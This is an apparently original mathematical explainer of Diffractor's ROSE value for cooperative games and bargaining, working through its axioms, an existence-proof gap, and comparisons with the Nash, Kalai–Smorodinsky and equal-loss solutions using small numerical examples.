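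Diffractor admits that these aren't obviously the right equations. One check adds a null player, who has a single action and always gets 0. Whichever rank the null player takes, the three-player equations should reduce to the two-player ones and give the null player nothing, and they do. The same check exposed a mistake in Diffractor's first attempt at the four-player version. But the equations from the Shapley plan also pass, so the check can't show which set is right. The two sets differ in player 1's payoff. In the Shapley version, players 2 and 3 respond to player 1 as a team, whereas here player 2 responds in its own interest and has to compensate player 3 for any help.

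That difference is enough to save the house. Diffractor proves that the new rule gives every player at least their maximin value and doesn't bring back the bomb, but the three-player equations are short enough to check by hand.

When the bomb, player 1, is ranked first, it can get only its own best payoff, which is 0, since nobody after it has a move. The bomb and the second-ranked housemate can get h − 1 together, all of which goes to the housemate. The last housemate gets the remaining h.

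If the bomb comes second, the first housemate and the bomb can get h − 1 between them. The bomb could get 0 by ignoring the housemate and exploding, so the first housemate gets h − 1, the bomb gets 0, and the last housemate gets h.

When the bomb is ranked last, it gets 0 and the two housemates can share 2h − 1. The second-ranked housemate could save the house without help and keep h − 1, so the first-ranked housemate gets h and the second gets h − 1.

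| Bomb's rank | Bomb | Higher-ranked housemate | Lower-ranked housemate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | h − 1 | h |
| Second | 0 | h − 1 | h |
| Last | 0 | h | h − 1 |

In every ranking, one housemate pays the dollar. Alice is the higher-ranked housemate half the time, so each housemate averages h − 1/2 and the bomb gets 0. The Shapley version would change only the middle row, giving h to the first housemate and −1 to the bomb.

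The table also shows that Diffractor gave up a property of the Shapley formula, under which a coalition's worth depends only on who is in it. If Alice is ranked first, she gets h − 1 when the bomb is second and h when Bob is second. So a group's worth depends on the order of the players outside it, and no rule that treats the outsiders as a single player can reproduce that.

### What holds and what doesn't

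Diffractor checked the ROSE value against a list of desirable properties, some from the axioms for the CoCo value. In the table, "proved" means Diffractor reports a proof for any number of players.

| Property | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | The values of two unrelated games add up, and multiplying all payoffs multiplies the values | Proved |
| Pareto optimality | The values add up to the largest total | Proved |
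| Lipschitz continuity | A small change in payoffs moves the values by at most a fixed multiple of it | Proved |
| Redundancy invariance | Adding mixtures of existing actions changes nothing | Proved |
| Threat resistance | Free buttons for destroying utility change nothing | Proved |
| Money redundancy | Letting players pay each other as an ordinary move changes nothing | Proved |
| Symmetry | Players in identical positions get the same | Proved |
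| Null player | A player with one action and a constant payoff of 0 gets 0 and doesn't affect the others | Proved |
| Maximin dominance | Nobody gets less than its maximin value | Proved |
| Upper cap ("sub-max") | Nobody gets more than its highest payoff in the game without payments | Proved |
| Monotonicity for the first-ranked player | With the most initiative, a player never loses by gaining an action | Proved |
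| Two-player reduction | A coalition's worth comes from a game between it and everybody else | Failed |
| Payoff dominance | A player who does better than another in every outcome gets at least as much | Left open by Diffractor; true for two players, false for three |

Threat resistance still holds with three players because the harm cancels out. If player 1 destroys 200 of player 3's money, T(123), T(23) and T(3) all fall by 200. Both square brackets subtract T(3), so neither changes. If player 1 destroys 200 of player 2's money, the two brackets fall by the same amount, so their difference does not change. The lower-ranked players also gain nothing by destroying anything, since a group's share never rises when somebody else's payoff falls.

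The bomb's maximin value is 0, which is also the most it can get, so maximin dominance and the upper cap together fix its value at 0 however many housemates there are. By symmetry, each of the m housemates then gets h − 1/m. The cap has less desirable consequences for a player who can do a lot for others but little for itself.

Symmetry depends on averaging over the rankings. Alice and Bob are in identical positions in the house, yet a particular ranking can give one of them a dollar more than the other. Most of the other properties hold in each ranking separately, so they would still hold if some rankings were more likely than others. Economists already use such weighted averages. *The value of being indispensable* (Stancsics, 2024) uses random order values, a family that includes the Shapley value and a weighted version of it, to model bargaining between a few central players and a continuum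 of fringe players.

Linearity, Pareto optimality, symmetry and the null-player property are close counterparts of the four axioms that single out the Shapley value. The ROSE value can satisfy them and still be a different rule because Shapley's theorem starts from coalitions with fixed worths, while the ROSE value starts from what the players can do. Kohlberg and Neyman's axioms for the CoCo value are a closer comparison. They consist of the same four requirements plus an axiom that entitles Bob to half of Alice's 40 dollars because he can destroy them, and the ROSE value violates that last axiom.

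Diffractor did not have time to prove payoff dominance, but was fairly sure it holds for two players. That case has a short proof. Suppose Alice does better than Bob in every outcome. If she has the initiative, she can commit to her part of Bob's favourite outcome, and he will reply with his part. She can therefore extract at least her payoff in that outcome, which is higher than Bob's highest payoff. Bob can never extract more than his highest payoff, so Alice extracts more than he does and her value is higher.

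The property fails with three players. Suppose Bob chooses between two outcomes, with payoffs to Alice, Bob and Carol of (1.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 100), and Alice and Carol can only make payments. Bob gets 1 in all six rankings, because he could earn that by choosing the outcome he prefers. Alice gets 1.1 in three rankings and 0.1 in the other three, so her value is 0.6, which is less than Bob's even though she is 0.1 ahead of him in both outcomes. This seems to count against the axiom more than against the rule, because Carol has to compensate Bob for his control over the choice, while Alice has no control and just happens to prefer the same outcome as Bob.

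The players in these formulas must randomize independently. Diffractor would have liked to let a group randomize jointly, but couldn't prove the upper cap in that case.

### Finding an exchange rate

Everything so far assumes money. To remove that assumption, Diffractor reuses the exchange-rate method that extended the CoCo value. The rates for each frontier outcome are again the importance weights under which it has the largest weighted sum of utilities. An outcome is a ROSE equilibrium if computing the ROSE values at its rates and converting them back gives the same outcome. In a pure bargaining problem, it is called a ROSE point.

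Suppose the law forbids the two hot-dog sellers from paying each other to stay away. If Alice gets the beach and Bob the airport, they earn (200, 50). If they swap, they earn (100, 100), and if both go to the beach, they earn (100, 50). They can still randomize between outcomes, so the frontier is the line segment from (200, 50) to (100, 100).

If we start with (200, 50), we can give both players a weight of 1, because this point has the largest unweighted sum. The ROSE values are then 175 and 75, as before. But the sellers can't reach this division without a payment, because when Alice averages 175, Bob can average at most 62.50. Most starting points likewise give a result beyond the frontier.

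At any point between the two ends of the line, Alice loses 2 for every 1 that Bob gains, so his weight is twice hers. Doubling his payoffs turns the three outcomes into (200, 100), (100, 200) and (100, 100), and the fourth, with both at the airport, into (50, 50). The two sellers are now in identical positions, and the largest total is 300, so each gets 150. In the original payoffs, this is (150, 75), which the sellers can reach by tossing a fair coin for the beach. The weights at this point lead back to the same point, so it is a ROSE equilibrium. No other positive weights give a ROSE equilibrium in this game.

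Like Nash's solution, ROSE equilibria don't depend on the scale or zero point of any player's utilities. They also inherit threat resistance and the maximin guarantee from the ROSE value.

### The missing existence proof

A rule that looks for a self-reproducing outcome is useful only if there always is one. Diffractor proved a general theorem meant to guarantee this for any way of valuing games with money, as long as it meets six conditions:

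1. Letting players lower their own payoffs changes no coalition's value, since nobody would want to.
2. A player who joins a coalition adds at least its own worst possible payoff.
3. Giving players a second action that does nothing has no effect.
4. The players' values add up to the largest total.
5. The values change continuously with the payoffs.
6. Add two options to the game, so that all the players can lower their own payoffs and can also hand out tiny bonuses or penalties to anybody. Then a player whose weight is exactly 0 still has a positive value.

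The added options in the last condition are tiny bonuses and penalties that round off corners in the frontier, such as the sellers' corner at (200, 50), where many different weights fit the same outcome. After rounding, each outcome on the frontier has one set of weights. The proof starts with a solution for the rounded game and then lets the bonuses and penalties shrink to zero. Finding a solution was hard even for the rounded game, because the standard fixed-point theorems need convex sets and the procedure doesn't produce them. Diffractor eventually used a more general kind of convexity from a 1991 paper by Horvath.

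The value must be positive because we convert a player's share back from the imaginary currency by dividing it by the player's weight, which could be close to 0. If the share stays positive as the weight shrinks towards 0, the converted payoff eventually exceeds anything the game could provide, so the proof can ignore outcomes with weights near 0. If the share shrinks too, the converted payoff could be anything, and the proof can't rule those outcomes out.

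The hot-dog sellers show how the CoCo and ROSE values differ here, even before anyone adds bonuses. Give Alice a weight of 1 and Bob a small weight w. Under the CoCo value, Bob's share is 50 + 50w, because he could halve Alice's profits by joining her at the beach, and that counts in his favour even if his own profits have almost no weight. Dividing by w converts his share to a payoff of 50/w + 50, which is 550 when w is 0.1 and keeps growing as w falls. Under the ROSE value, his share is 75w, which converts to 75 for any positive w and becomes 0/0 at w = 0.

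So the ROSE value fails the sixth condition, and the upper cap makes this unavoidable. A player with a weight of 0 has converted payoffs of 0 in every outcome, so the cap keeps its ROSE value from going above 0. The others offer a player the smallest payment that will make it hand out its bonuses, which is 0 for a player with a weight of 0.

Every game may still have a ROSE equilibrium despite this gap in the proof. The six conditions are enough to guarantee one but may not all be necessary, and Diffractor hoped to rescue most of the proof with a finer argument about weights near 0. The limiting step is sound, since Diffractor showed that if a series of games approaches a final game, and their ROSE equilibria approach an outcome, then that outcome is a ROSE equilibrium of the final game. But until the gap is closed, somebody could apply the rule to a game without money and find no answer.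 A game may also have several ROSE equilibria, as some pure bargaining problems do.

Diffractor uses a condition like the sixth to show that equilibria lie strictly on the Pareto frontier, so that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Because the sixth condition fails, ROSE equilibria have only the weaker guarantee that no change would make everybody better off at once.

Calvo's *Random Marginal and Random Removal values* derives two other rules that work without money from models of the bargaining process. Each always selects one division, and one of them agrees with the Shapley value when there is money. But both rules take as given what every coalition can achieve, which is itself in dispute in a game with threats. The ROSE value starts a step earlier, from the actions available to each player.

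### Computation and proposed variants

Computing the ROSE value exactly takes a lot of computation because it averages over all rankings of the players. Ten players have 3,628,800 rankings, and twenty have more than two billion billion. The Shapley formula also averages over rankings, but it needs only one number for each coalition, and ten players form only 1,023 coalitions. This shortcut doesn't fully work for the ROSE value, because a group's worth depends on the order of the players after it.

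Diffractor suggests sampling some rankings at random and averaging the results. This would work well if a computer could solve each ranking quickly, but whether it can is an open question. The formula for the first-ranked player has two innermost terms with two players, four with three and eight with four. The maximizations are also nested, so evaluating one strategy for player 1 requires finding the best replies of every player ranked below.

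ProgramCrafter (2024) proposed two variants in an August LessWrong post, *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*, and asked whether anybody had written about them or had ideas for developing them. Nobody answered. The first variant, qROSE (the "q" is for "quantum"), averages over sequences in which a player can act several times, such as A, B, A, A, C, B. ProgramCrafter recognized that it is hard to decide how to weight these sequences. Three players have only six rankings, so it is natural to count them equally. But sequences with repeats can be any length, so there are infinitely many of them and equal weights can't add up to 1. qROSE would also need a definition of what a second turn means for a player who has already committed to a strategy.

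The other variant, lROSE, has leaky payments, where only a fraction α of the money sent arrives. ProgramCrafter gives no example, but the field example shows the effect. Bob earns 40 if he keeps the field and 30 if he shares it, and sharing is worth 60 to Alice. If 80 per cent of a payment arrives, she has to send 12.50 for Bob to receive the 10 he needs, which leaves her with 47.50 instead of 50. If less than a sixth arrives, even her whole 60 isn't enough, and he keeps the field. There is no longer a single largest total to divide, because the total depends on how much the players pay each other. One could treat leaky payments as ordinary moves in a game without money and look for a ROSE equilibrium, but then the missing existence proof matters here too.

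Nobody seems to have published a fix for that proof. In comments after the post, Diffractor mentioned a candidate for a more threat-resistant rule but was unsure how to extend it beyond two players. They later replaced it with another candidate that still needed a lot of work. Diffractor's later posts were mostly about decision theory and optimization under uncertainty.

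## ROSE points when there is no money

In a pure bargaining problem, two players either agree on an outcome or get their disagreement payoffs, and neither can do anything else to the other. Alice and Bob's holiday is an example, with payoffs of (6, 2) for the mountains, (2, 4) for the coast and (0, 0) for staying home. Nash wrote his 1950 rule for these problems, so they are a good place to compare it with ROSE.

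In such a problem, requiring a ROSE point to reproduce itself at its own exchange rates reduces to a condition on how much each player gives up.

### Equal losses instead of equal gains

Alice's favourite deal is the mountains, worth 6 to her, and Bob's is the coast, worth 4 to him. Either would accept the other's favourite rather than stay at home. The ideal point is (6, 4), the highest payoff each player could get while the other does no worse than at the disagreement point. No plan gives them both payoffs at once. At a ROSE point, both fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount, measured in the imaginary currency.

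Along the line from the mountains to the coast, Bob's utility counts double. Halfway along it, at (4, 3), Alice gives up 2 and Bob gives up 1, which also counts as 2. So (4, 3) is the ROSE point, and the pair can reach it by tossing a fair coin between the two destinations. (Diffractor illustrates ROSE points with diagrams and almost no figures, so the calculations in these examples are original, apart from two credited to their sources.)

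The condition follows from the ROSE formula. Write a1 and a2 for the ideal payoffs of Alice and Bob, x1 and x2 for their payoffs at some frontier outcome, and w1 and w2 for the weights there. The largest total in the currency is w1x1 + w2x2. If Alice has the initiative, the most she can extract is w1a1, which she gets by committing to her favourite deal and leaving Bob to accept it or walk away. Bob can likewise extract w2a2. Alice's ROSE value is therefore:

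½(w1x1 + w2x2) + ½(w1a1 − w2a2)

The outcome reproduces itself if this equals w1x1, her payoff there in the same currency. That happens exactly when:

w1(a1 − x1) = w2(a2 − x2)

Nash's solution has a similar description, which de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, credits to Harsanyi. With d1 and d2 for the disagreement payoffs, the weights at Nash's solution satisfy:

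w1(x1 − d1) = w2(x2 − d2)

Nash's rule equalizes weighted gains, measured up from the disagreement point, while a ROSE point equalizes weighted losses, measured down from the ideal point. In Nash's solution to the holiday example, (5, 2.5), Alice gains 5 and Bob gains 2.5, which is also 5 after weighting.

The idea of sharing losses is older than ROSE. *The Equal Loss Choice Function Revisited* traces it to work by Yu (1973) and Freimer and Yu (1976) on rules that choose the outcome closest to the ideal point. One of these is the equal-loss solution, which Chun characterized by axioms in 1988. It requires a1 − x1 = a2 − x2, so one unit of Alice's utility always counts the same as one of Bob's. For the holiday it gives (4.67, 2.67), where each loses 1.33. If we double all of Bob's numbers, which doesn't change his preferences, it gives (4, 3) in the original units. This is the ROSE point,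 because after the doubling one unit of Alice's utility also trades for one of Bob's along the frontier.

Fixed weights can produce odd results when the players have very different amounts at stake. If Alice can get at most 10 and Bob at most 1, with a straight frontier between them, equal losses leave Alice with 9.09 and Bob with 0.09. Herrero Blanco and Marco Gil (1992), in *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems*, point out that the equal-loss solution can leave somebody worse off than no agreement would. For example, if three players can get at most 10, 10 and 1, a common loss of more than 1 takes the third player below zero.

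A ROSE point must also have positive weights for both players, which rules out degenerate solutions to the ROSE condition. At the mountains, for example, Alice loses nothing. If Bob's weight were 0, his weighted loss would also be 0, and the condition would hold. Alice could then get everything she wants by treating Bob's utility as worthless.

### What happens when the disagreement point moves

The rules differ more clearly when the frontier is curved. Suppose Alice's payoff x and Bob's payoff y can be any nonnegative pair on or below the curve y = 1 − x², and both get 0 if they disagree. The ideal point is (1, 1). At a point (x, y) on the curve, the slope gives weights of 2x for Alice and 1 for Bob.

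The ROSE condition is 2x(1 − x) = 1 − y. Since 1 − y equals x², the solutions are x = 2/3 and the degenerate x = 0, which leaves Alice with nothing. Nash's condition is 2x · x = 1 − x², which gives x = 0.577. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is the point where the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point crosses the frontier, which here is (0.618, 0.618).

The table gives the results for this disagreement point and two others, with Alice's payoff first.

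| Disagreement point | ROSE | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.667, 0.556) | (0.577, 0.667) | (0.618, 0.618) | (0.618, 0.618) |
| (0, −1) | (0.667, 0.556) | (0.816, 0.333) | (0.732, 0.464) | (0.618, 0.618) |
| (0, 0.5) | (0.471, 0.778) | (0.408, 0.833) | (0.437, 0.809) | (0.478, 0.771) |

In the second row, disagreement is worse for Bob. Nash's rule halves his payoff, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's lowers it too. The ROSE point does not move, because the disagreement point affects it only through the ideal point. Alice's favourite deal was already (1, 0), and no deal gives her more, however bad disagreement is for Bob.

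In the third row, Bob now has an alternative worth 0.5. He would reject (1, 0), and Alice can get at most 0.707, which leaves him with exactly 0.5. The ideal point falls to (0.707, 1) and the ROSE point moves in Bob's favour.

Diffractor illustrates this with two people who settle on a deal and then learn that they will be eaten by sharks if they disagree. They should keep the deal, unless one of them was relying on the old disagreement point to limit what the other could ask for. That player has lost the limit and will have to concede more.

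So far, this resembles the outside option principle, under which an alternative only sets a minimum for a player's share. But as an alternative becomes more valuable, the ROSE point responds sooner. The table illustrates this with Bob's payoff in the holiday example, for different values of the visit to his friend.

| Value of the visit | Nash | Nash from (0, 0), with the visit as a minimum | ROSE |
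|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

A visit worth up to 2 to Bob doesn't change the ROSE point, because Alice's favourite deal, the mountains, already gives him 2. If the visit is worth 3, the most she can ask for is (4, 3), and the ROSE point is halfway between that and the coast. The visit changes the ROSE point once it is worth more to Bob than Alice's favourite deal, even if it is worth less than his share.

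Bob also gains nothing from spoiling Alice's time at home, since his favourite deal, the coast, still gives her 2. The threat that helped him under Nash's rule therefore doesn't change the ROSE point, but a friend whose company is worth 1 doesn't change it either. An alternative, honest or nasty, changes the ROSE point only when it rules out a deal that the other player would otherwise have asked for.

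This invariance holds only when the available deals, rather than the other player's fallback, limit each player's favourite deal. It fails in Diffractor's own example of ROSE agreeing with the older rules. Alice will sell a widget for anything above 5, Bob will pay anything up to 13, and the ROSE price is 9, as it is under Nash's rule. Now suppose going without the widget becomes worse for Bob, so he would pay up to 17. Alice's favourite deal is now a price of 17 instead of 13, and the ROSE price rises to 11. Nash's rule also gives 11, so ROSE gives Bob no protection here.

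A threat can even hurt Bob more under ROSE than under Nash's rule. Suppose the curve y = 1 − x² continues below zero, so that Alice can ask Bob to accept a loss. If he loses 1 when they disagree, she can ask for as much as 1.414, and the ROSE point becomes (0.943, 0.111). Bob's payoff falls from 0.556 to 0.111, compared with a fall from 0.667 to 0.333 under Nash's rule. This doesn't contradict the threat-resistance axiom, which covers only harm that takes place whether or not the players agree. But anyone who relies on the invariance has to know which deals are possible, including those nobody expects to choose.

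### Better than a coin toss

If Alice and Bob toss a fair coin and the winner picks any deal the loser wouldn't walk away from, their expected payoffs make up the random-dictator point. In the holiday example, this point is (4, 3), which is also the ROSE point. For the curve y = 1 − x² with disagreement at (0, 0), it is (0.5, 0.5), and the ROSE point gives both players more.

Diffractor states that every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as the random-dictator point, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let b be what Bob gets from Alice's favourite deal. The ROSE point has the largest weighted total on the frontier, so its total is at least that of Alice's favourite:

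w1x1 + w2x2 ≥ w1a1 + w2b

Rearranging gives:

w2(x2 − b) ≥ w1(a1 − x1)

By the ROSE condition, the right-hand side equals w2(a2 − x2). Bob's weight is positive, so we can divide by it:

x2 − b ≥ a2 − x2, and therefore x2 ≥ ½(a2 + b)

The last expression is Bob's expected payoff from the coin toss, since he gets a2 if he wins and b if he loses. Swapping the names proves the same for Alice.

Diffractor draws a practical rule from this: reject any settlement that one side would give up for the coin toss. Another advantage of the toss is that neither player gains by misstating its favourite outcome, though a loser could still exaggerate its fallback to restrict the winner's choice.

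Nash's rule can give a player less than the coin does on average. In the holiday example, it gives Bob 2.5, less than the coin's average of 3. For the curve with disagreement at (0, −1), Nash's rule gives him 0.333 and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives him 0.464, both less than the 0.5 he would get from the coin.

This seems to conflict with a known theorem. In 1983 Hervé Moulin showed that Nash's rule is the only one with a single answer that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and midpoint domination. The first condition, which comes from Nash's own list, requires that removing options the players would not have chosen leaves the outcome unchanged. The second requires that each player get at least the average of what they would get under each player's favourite deal, where no favourite may leave anyone below the disagreement point. That average sounds like the random-dictator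 point, and de Clippel describes it in those terms.

The explanation lies in de Clippel's assumption that a player can always give up some utility to raise the other's, at some exchange rate, as long as both do at least as well as they would by disagreeing. Alice's favourite deal then leaves Bob with only his disagreement payoff, because otherwise she could take more. Midpoint domination therefore guarantees each player at least the average of their ideal payoff and their disagreement payoff. For the holiday these averages are (3, 2), which (5, 2.5) beats. But the mountains leave Bob with 2 rather than 0, so the real coin toss is worth more to him than the midpoint in the theorem.

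de Clippel gives a small example in which Nash's rule fails once we drop the assumption. The players can have any mixture of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and disagreement gives (0, 0). Nash's rule chooses (1, 1), which is also the second player's favourite deal. The coin toss gives (1.5, 0.5), so the first player would rather toss the coin. The only ROSE point is (1.5, 0.5) itself.

Moulin's theorem also implies that any rule other than Nash's that satisfies midpoint domination must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. ROSE points satisfy the first and violate the second. On the earlier curve y = 1 − x², with disagreement at (0, 0), neither rule selects a deal that gives Alice more than 0.8. Removing all such deals leaves Nash's solution unchanged, but it moves the ROSE point from (0.667, 0.556) to (0.533, 0.716), because Alice can no longer start from a demand of 1. Whether that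 is a fault depends on whether an extreme demand that nobody will meet should affect the outcome.

Midpoint domination remains an active topic. *Iterated egalitarian compromise solution to bargaining problems and midpoint domination* (2018) notes that the equal-loss solution violates it and proposes a new rule that satisfies it. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) derives a rule from five standard axioms, including this one. Under that rule, each player gets its midpoint, and the players then split the remainder equally. An equal split requires a common unit of utility. ROSE points avoid this requirement by using the slope of the frontier.

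### Why there can be several ROSE points

Nash's rule picks one outcome for every bargaining problem, but a problem can have more than one ROSE point. For example, if the frontier consists of two straight lines, from (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.8) and from there to (1, 0), and the disagreement point is (0, 0), then the ideal point is (1, 1) and there are three ROSE points.

| ROSE point | Alice's loss | Bob's loss | Weights (Alice, Bob) | Weighted loss for each |
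|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.875) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1, 4 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0.2 |
| (0.875, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4, 1 | 0.5 |

Alice and Bob are in identical positions, and both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's give (0.8, 0.8). But each lopsided outcome can be justified by an exchange rate between their utilities. On the first line, Alice gives up 4 units of utility for each unit Bob gains, so Bob's utility counts four times as much as hers, and a loss of 4 for her balances a loss of 1 for him.

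The problem gets worse as the corner moves outwards. If it is at (0.99, 0.99), both players can get nearly everything they want. One of the ROSE points is still (0.5, 0.995), where, compared with the corner, Alice gives up almost half of her payoff so that Bob gains 0.005. She does no worse than she would by tossing the coin, but it's hard to see why anyone would recommend this outcome.

There can be several ROSE points because the ROSE condition uses the players' losses instead of their gains. Nash's condition picks out the frontier point where the product of the gains is largest. Curves along which that product is constant bend the opposite way from the frontier, so the highest one that reaches it touches it once. The ROSE condition picks out points where the product of the losses, (a1 − x1)(a2 − x2), is stationary, meaning that a small move along the frontier doesn't change it to a first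 approximation, as at a peak or the bottom of a dip. Curves along which this product is constant bend the same way as the frontier, so several of them can touch it. In the example, the product of losses is 0.0625 at the two lopsided points, which are peaks, and 0.04 at the corner, which is the bottom of the dip between them. Rounding off the corner wouldn't help, because two peaks always have a low point between them.

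Sudhölter and Zarzuelo (2013), in *Extending the Nash solution to choice problems with reference points*, cover both cases with one formula. They start from any reference point and look for an outcome on the frontier where every player's weighted distance from that point is the same. If the players can achieve the reference point, it acts as a disagreement point, and the distances are gains. If they can't, it acts as a set of claims that they have to cut back, as creditors do in a bankruptcy, and the distances are losses. For gains, the formula gives a single answer when the set of possible outcomes is convex. For losses, a single answer is guaranteed only if the frontier is straight or bends inwards, and it never bends inwards when the players can draw lots.

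A ROSE point is the loss version of this formula with the ideal point as the claims. Mariotti and Villar (2005), in *The Nash rationing problem*, had already studied how to divide losses among people whose utilities can't be compared, and proved that no rule with a single answer satisfies the obvious translation of Nash's axioms to losses. So the multiplicity also appears when economists treat losses the way Nash treated gains, and isn't peculiar to Diffractor's construction of ROSE. Mariotti and Villar's claims are given in advance, though, whereas the ideal point changes when somebody adds or removes an extreme option.

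One could break ties by keeping only the outcomes with the largest product of losses. Sudhölter and Zarzuelo consider this variant of their rule and show that it satisfies all of their axioms except independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example, it would keep the two lopsided points and discard (0.8, 0.8), the point most people would want.

For two-player bargaining problems, the product of losses settles whether a ROSE point exists, a question Diffractor left open for games in general. At least one exists whenever the ideal point is out of reach. The product is 0 at each player's favourite deal, where that player loses nothing, and positive between those two deals, so it peaks somewhere between them. The peak can't be at an outward corner, because the product rises as the players move away from such a corner in at least one direction. The frontier therefore has a definite slope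 at the peak, and the ROSE condition holds there with positive weights.

### Bargaining over which point to choose

A commenter on Diffractor's post asked what happens if Alice wants one ROSE point and Bob wants another, which would leave them with a bargaining problem. Diffractor's preferred answer was to treat the choice among ROSE points as a new bargaining problem, find its ROSE points, and repeat while several remain. Harsanyi had a similar idea for games with several of the older equilibria that generalize the CoCo value. He also suggested that with many players, a mediocre equilibrium might survive because nobody could compute a better one nearby.

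Diffractor wasn't sure what the disagreement point should be in the later rounds, but proposed that each round should raise it. In the example with the corner at (0.8, 0.8), each player gets at least 0.5 at every ROSE point, so Alice and Bob can agree to take (0.5, 0.5) if they fail to choose one. With this new disagreement point, neither can ask for more than 0.875, and the ROSE points are (0.688, 0.828), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.828, 0.688). Each player now gets at least 0.688, so the next disagreement point is (0.688, 0.688), followed by (0.758, 0.758) and (0.784, 0.784). Each round shrinks the gap to 0.8 to three-eighths of its previous size, and after ten rounds the gap is less than 0.0001.

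A much older procedure of Raiffa's would produce the same fallbacks here. As de Clippel describes it, the players treat the coin-toss point as a partial agreement, then toss for the rest, and repeat this until they reach the frontier. Both procedures lead to the sensible outcome in this symmetric example. Diffractor hadn't proved that the rounds converge in general, and didn't know how to define them for more than two players.

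Partial agreements can also change the ROSE point. de Clippel proves that Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies midpoint domination and gives the same solution when the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. (With more than two players, the proof needs a smooth frontier.) ROSE points satisfy the first condition, so they must sometimes violate the second. On the curve y = 1 − x² with disagreement at (0, 0), the ROSE point is (0.667, 0.556). If the players first guarantee themselves half of those payoffs, it moves to (0.626, 0.608). Bob would therefore want a partial agreement before the main bargaining, but Alice wouldn't.

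A commenter objected that the rounds approach the frontier without ever reaching it. This is true in the example, where each round leaves a smaller copy of the previous problem. The commenter thought the rounds only moved the problem up a level, where players could again use threats to force their favourite ROSE point. The slices in dispute may be tiny, but one obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything unless it loses nothing.

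Diffractor answered that if the third round failed, the players would get the third fallback, which is already close to the frontier, and that they could also stop after ten rounds. On the obstinate player, Diffractor said that nobody can prevent others from behaving badly, but one can act so that they don't gain by it. The commenter asked how to do that if the players can't leave the game. Diffractor referred to Yudkowsky's rule of making sure that the other side does worse from an unfair deal than from a fair one. The commenter then asked for a demonstration that a bully never gains under this rule, but the exchange doesn't contain one.

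Yudkowsky's rule is harder to apply here than in the 100-dollar case because it takes each player's idea of fairness as given, and three different ideas satisfy the ROSE condition. If Alice holds out for (0.875, 0.5) and Bob for (0.5, 0.875), each caps the other at 0.5, and both get 0.3 less than they could have at the corner.

The rounds help only if the fallbacks are binding. If Alice and Bob must honour them, a refusal by Bob in the sixth round lowers her payoff by at most 0.006 compared with the corner, and lowers his by the same amount. If he can go back on the earlier rounds, he can threaten her with (0, 0) again, as he could before they started.

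## Threats that still pay, and benefits that go unpaid

Diffractor's threat-resistance axiom covers buttons that do the same damage whatever the victim does. But an extortionist will usually arrange for Bob to suffer only if he doesn't give in, and under the ROSE value this kind of threat still benefits the extortionist.

### A threat with a way out

Bob drives a bus between two towns. If he takes the direct road, he earns 50 and Alice gets nothing. If he takes the longer road past Alice's café, he earns 20 and she earns 10 from his passengers. The direct road is better for him and has the larger total payoff, so the ROSE value is (0, 50), with Alice's payoff first.

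Suppose Alice can harm Bob without losing anything herself. She could slash his tyres, which would make him lose 50 on either road. Or she could sabotage only the direct road, with a log that would make him lose 50 there or with spikes that would make him lose 1,000.

| Alice's move | Direct road | Past the café | Largest total | Bob's best payoff | Extractable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
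| Nothing | (0, 50) | (10, 20) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Slashed tyres | (0, 0) | (10, −30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log | (0, 0) | (10, 20) | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Spikes | (0, −950) | (10, 20) | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Alice can extract the difference between the largest total and Bob's best payoff. Slashing the tyres lowers both by 50, so the difference stays at zero. The axiom relies on these two drops being equal. The log lowers the total by only 20, because the pair can still use the café road, but it lowers Bob's best payoff by 30.

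If Alice has the initiative, she puts the log down. Bob would then go past the café, which is worth 10 to her, so he offers her 10 to clear the direct road, takes that road, and keeps 40. If Bob has the initiative, he commits to the direct road, and Alice gains nothing by blocking it, so he keeps 50. On average, Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 45.

Spikes give the same result as the log. If the damage is below 20, Bob would still take the direct road, so the threat is worth nothing. The threat's value to Alice rises as the damage goes from 20 to 30, then stays at 5. If putting the log down lowers her own payoff by 4, she can extract only 6, and the threat is worth 3.

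The same threat gains Alice more under the CoCo value. If she threatens to slash Bob's tyres so badly that he would lose 1,000, she gains half of that, 500. For the spikes, the method in *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) starts by splitting the largest total equally, giving each 25. In the contest over the difference between their payoffs, Bob would go past the café and be 10 ahead, since the spiked road would leave him 950 behind. Half of his lead is 5, so Alice gets 20 and Bob 30.

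The log gives (20, 30) as well. Alice's payoff under the CoCo value is half the damage only until the damage reaches 40, because beyond that Bob would rather take the café road. So when the victim has a way out, more destructive threats don't always earn more under the CoCo value either. Here Alice gets 20 under the CoCo value and 5 under the ROSE value.

### What a threat can win

Diffractor's claim about conditional threats is that they pay in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them, not to how much they hurt. For moves that only destroy value, compared with something the player could already do, this follows from the formula:

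Alice's ROSE value = ½M + ½(sA − sB)

Such a move can't raise M, the largest total. It also gives Alice no reply that she likes better than her old ones, so it can't change sB, which is what Bob can extract when he has the initiative. It can raise only sA. But Alice can never extract more than her highest payoff in the game, because she can't keep more than the total minus what Bob would get by doing what she wants. So the most she can gain from threats is:

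½(her highest payoff − what she could extract before)

In the bus example this is ½(10 − 0) = 5, and the log already wins all of it.

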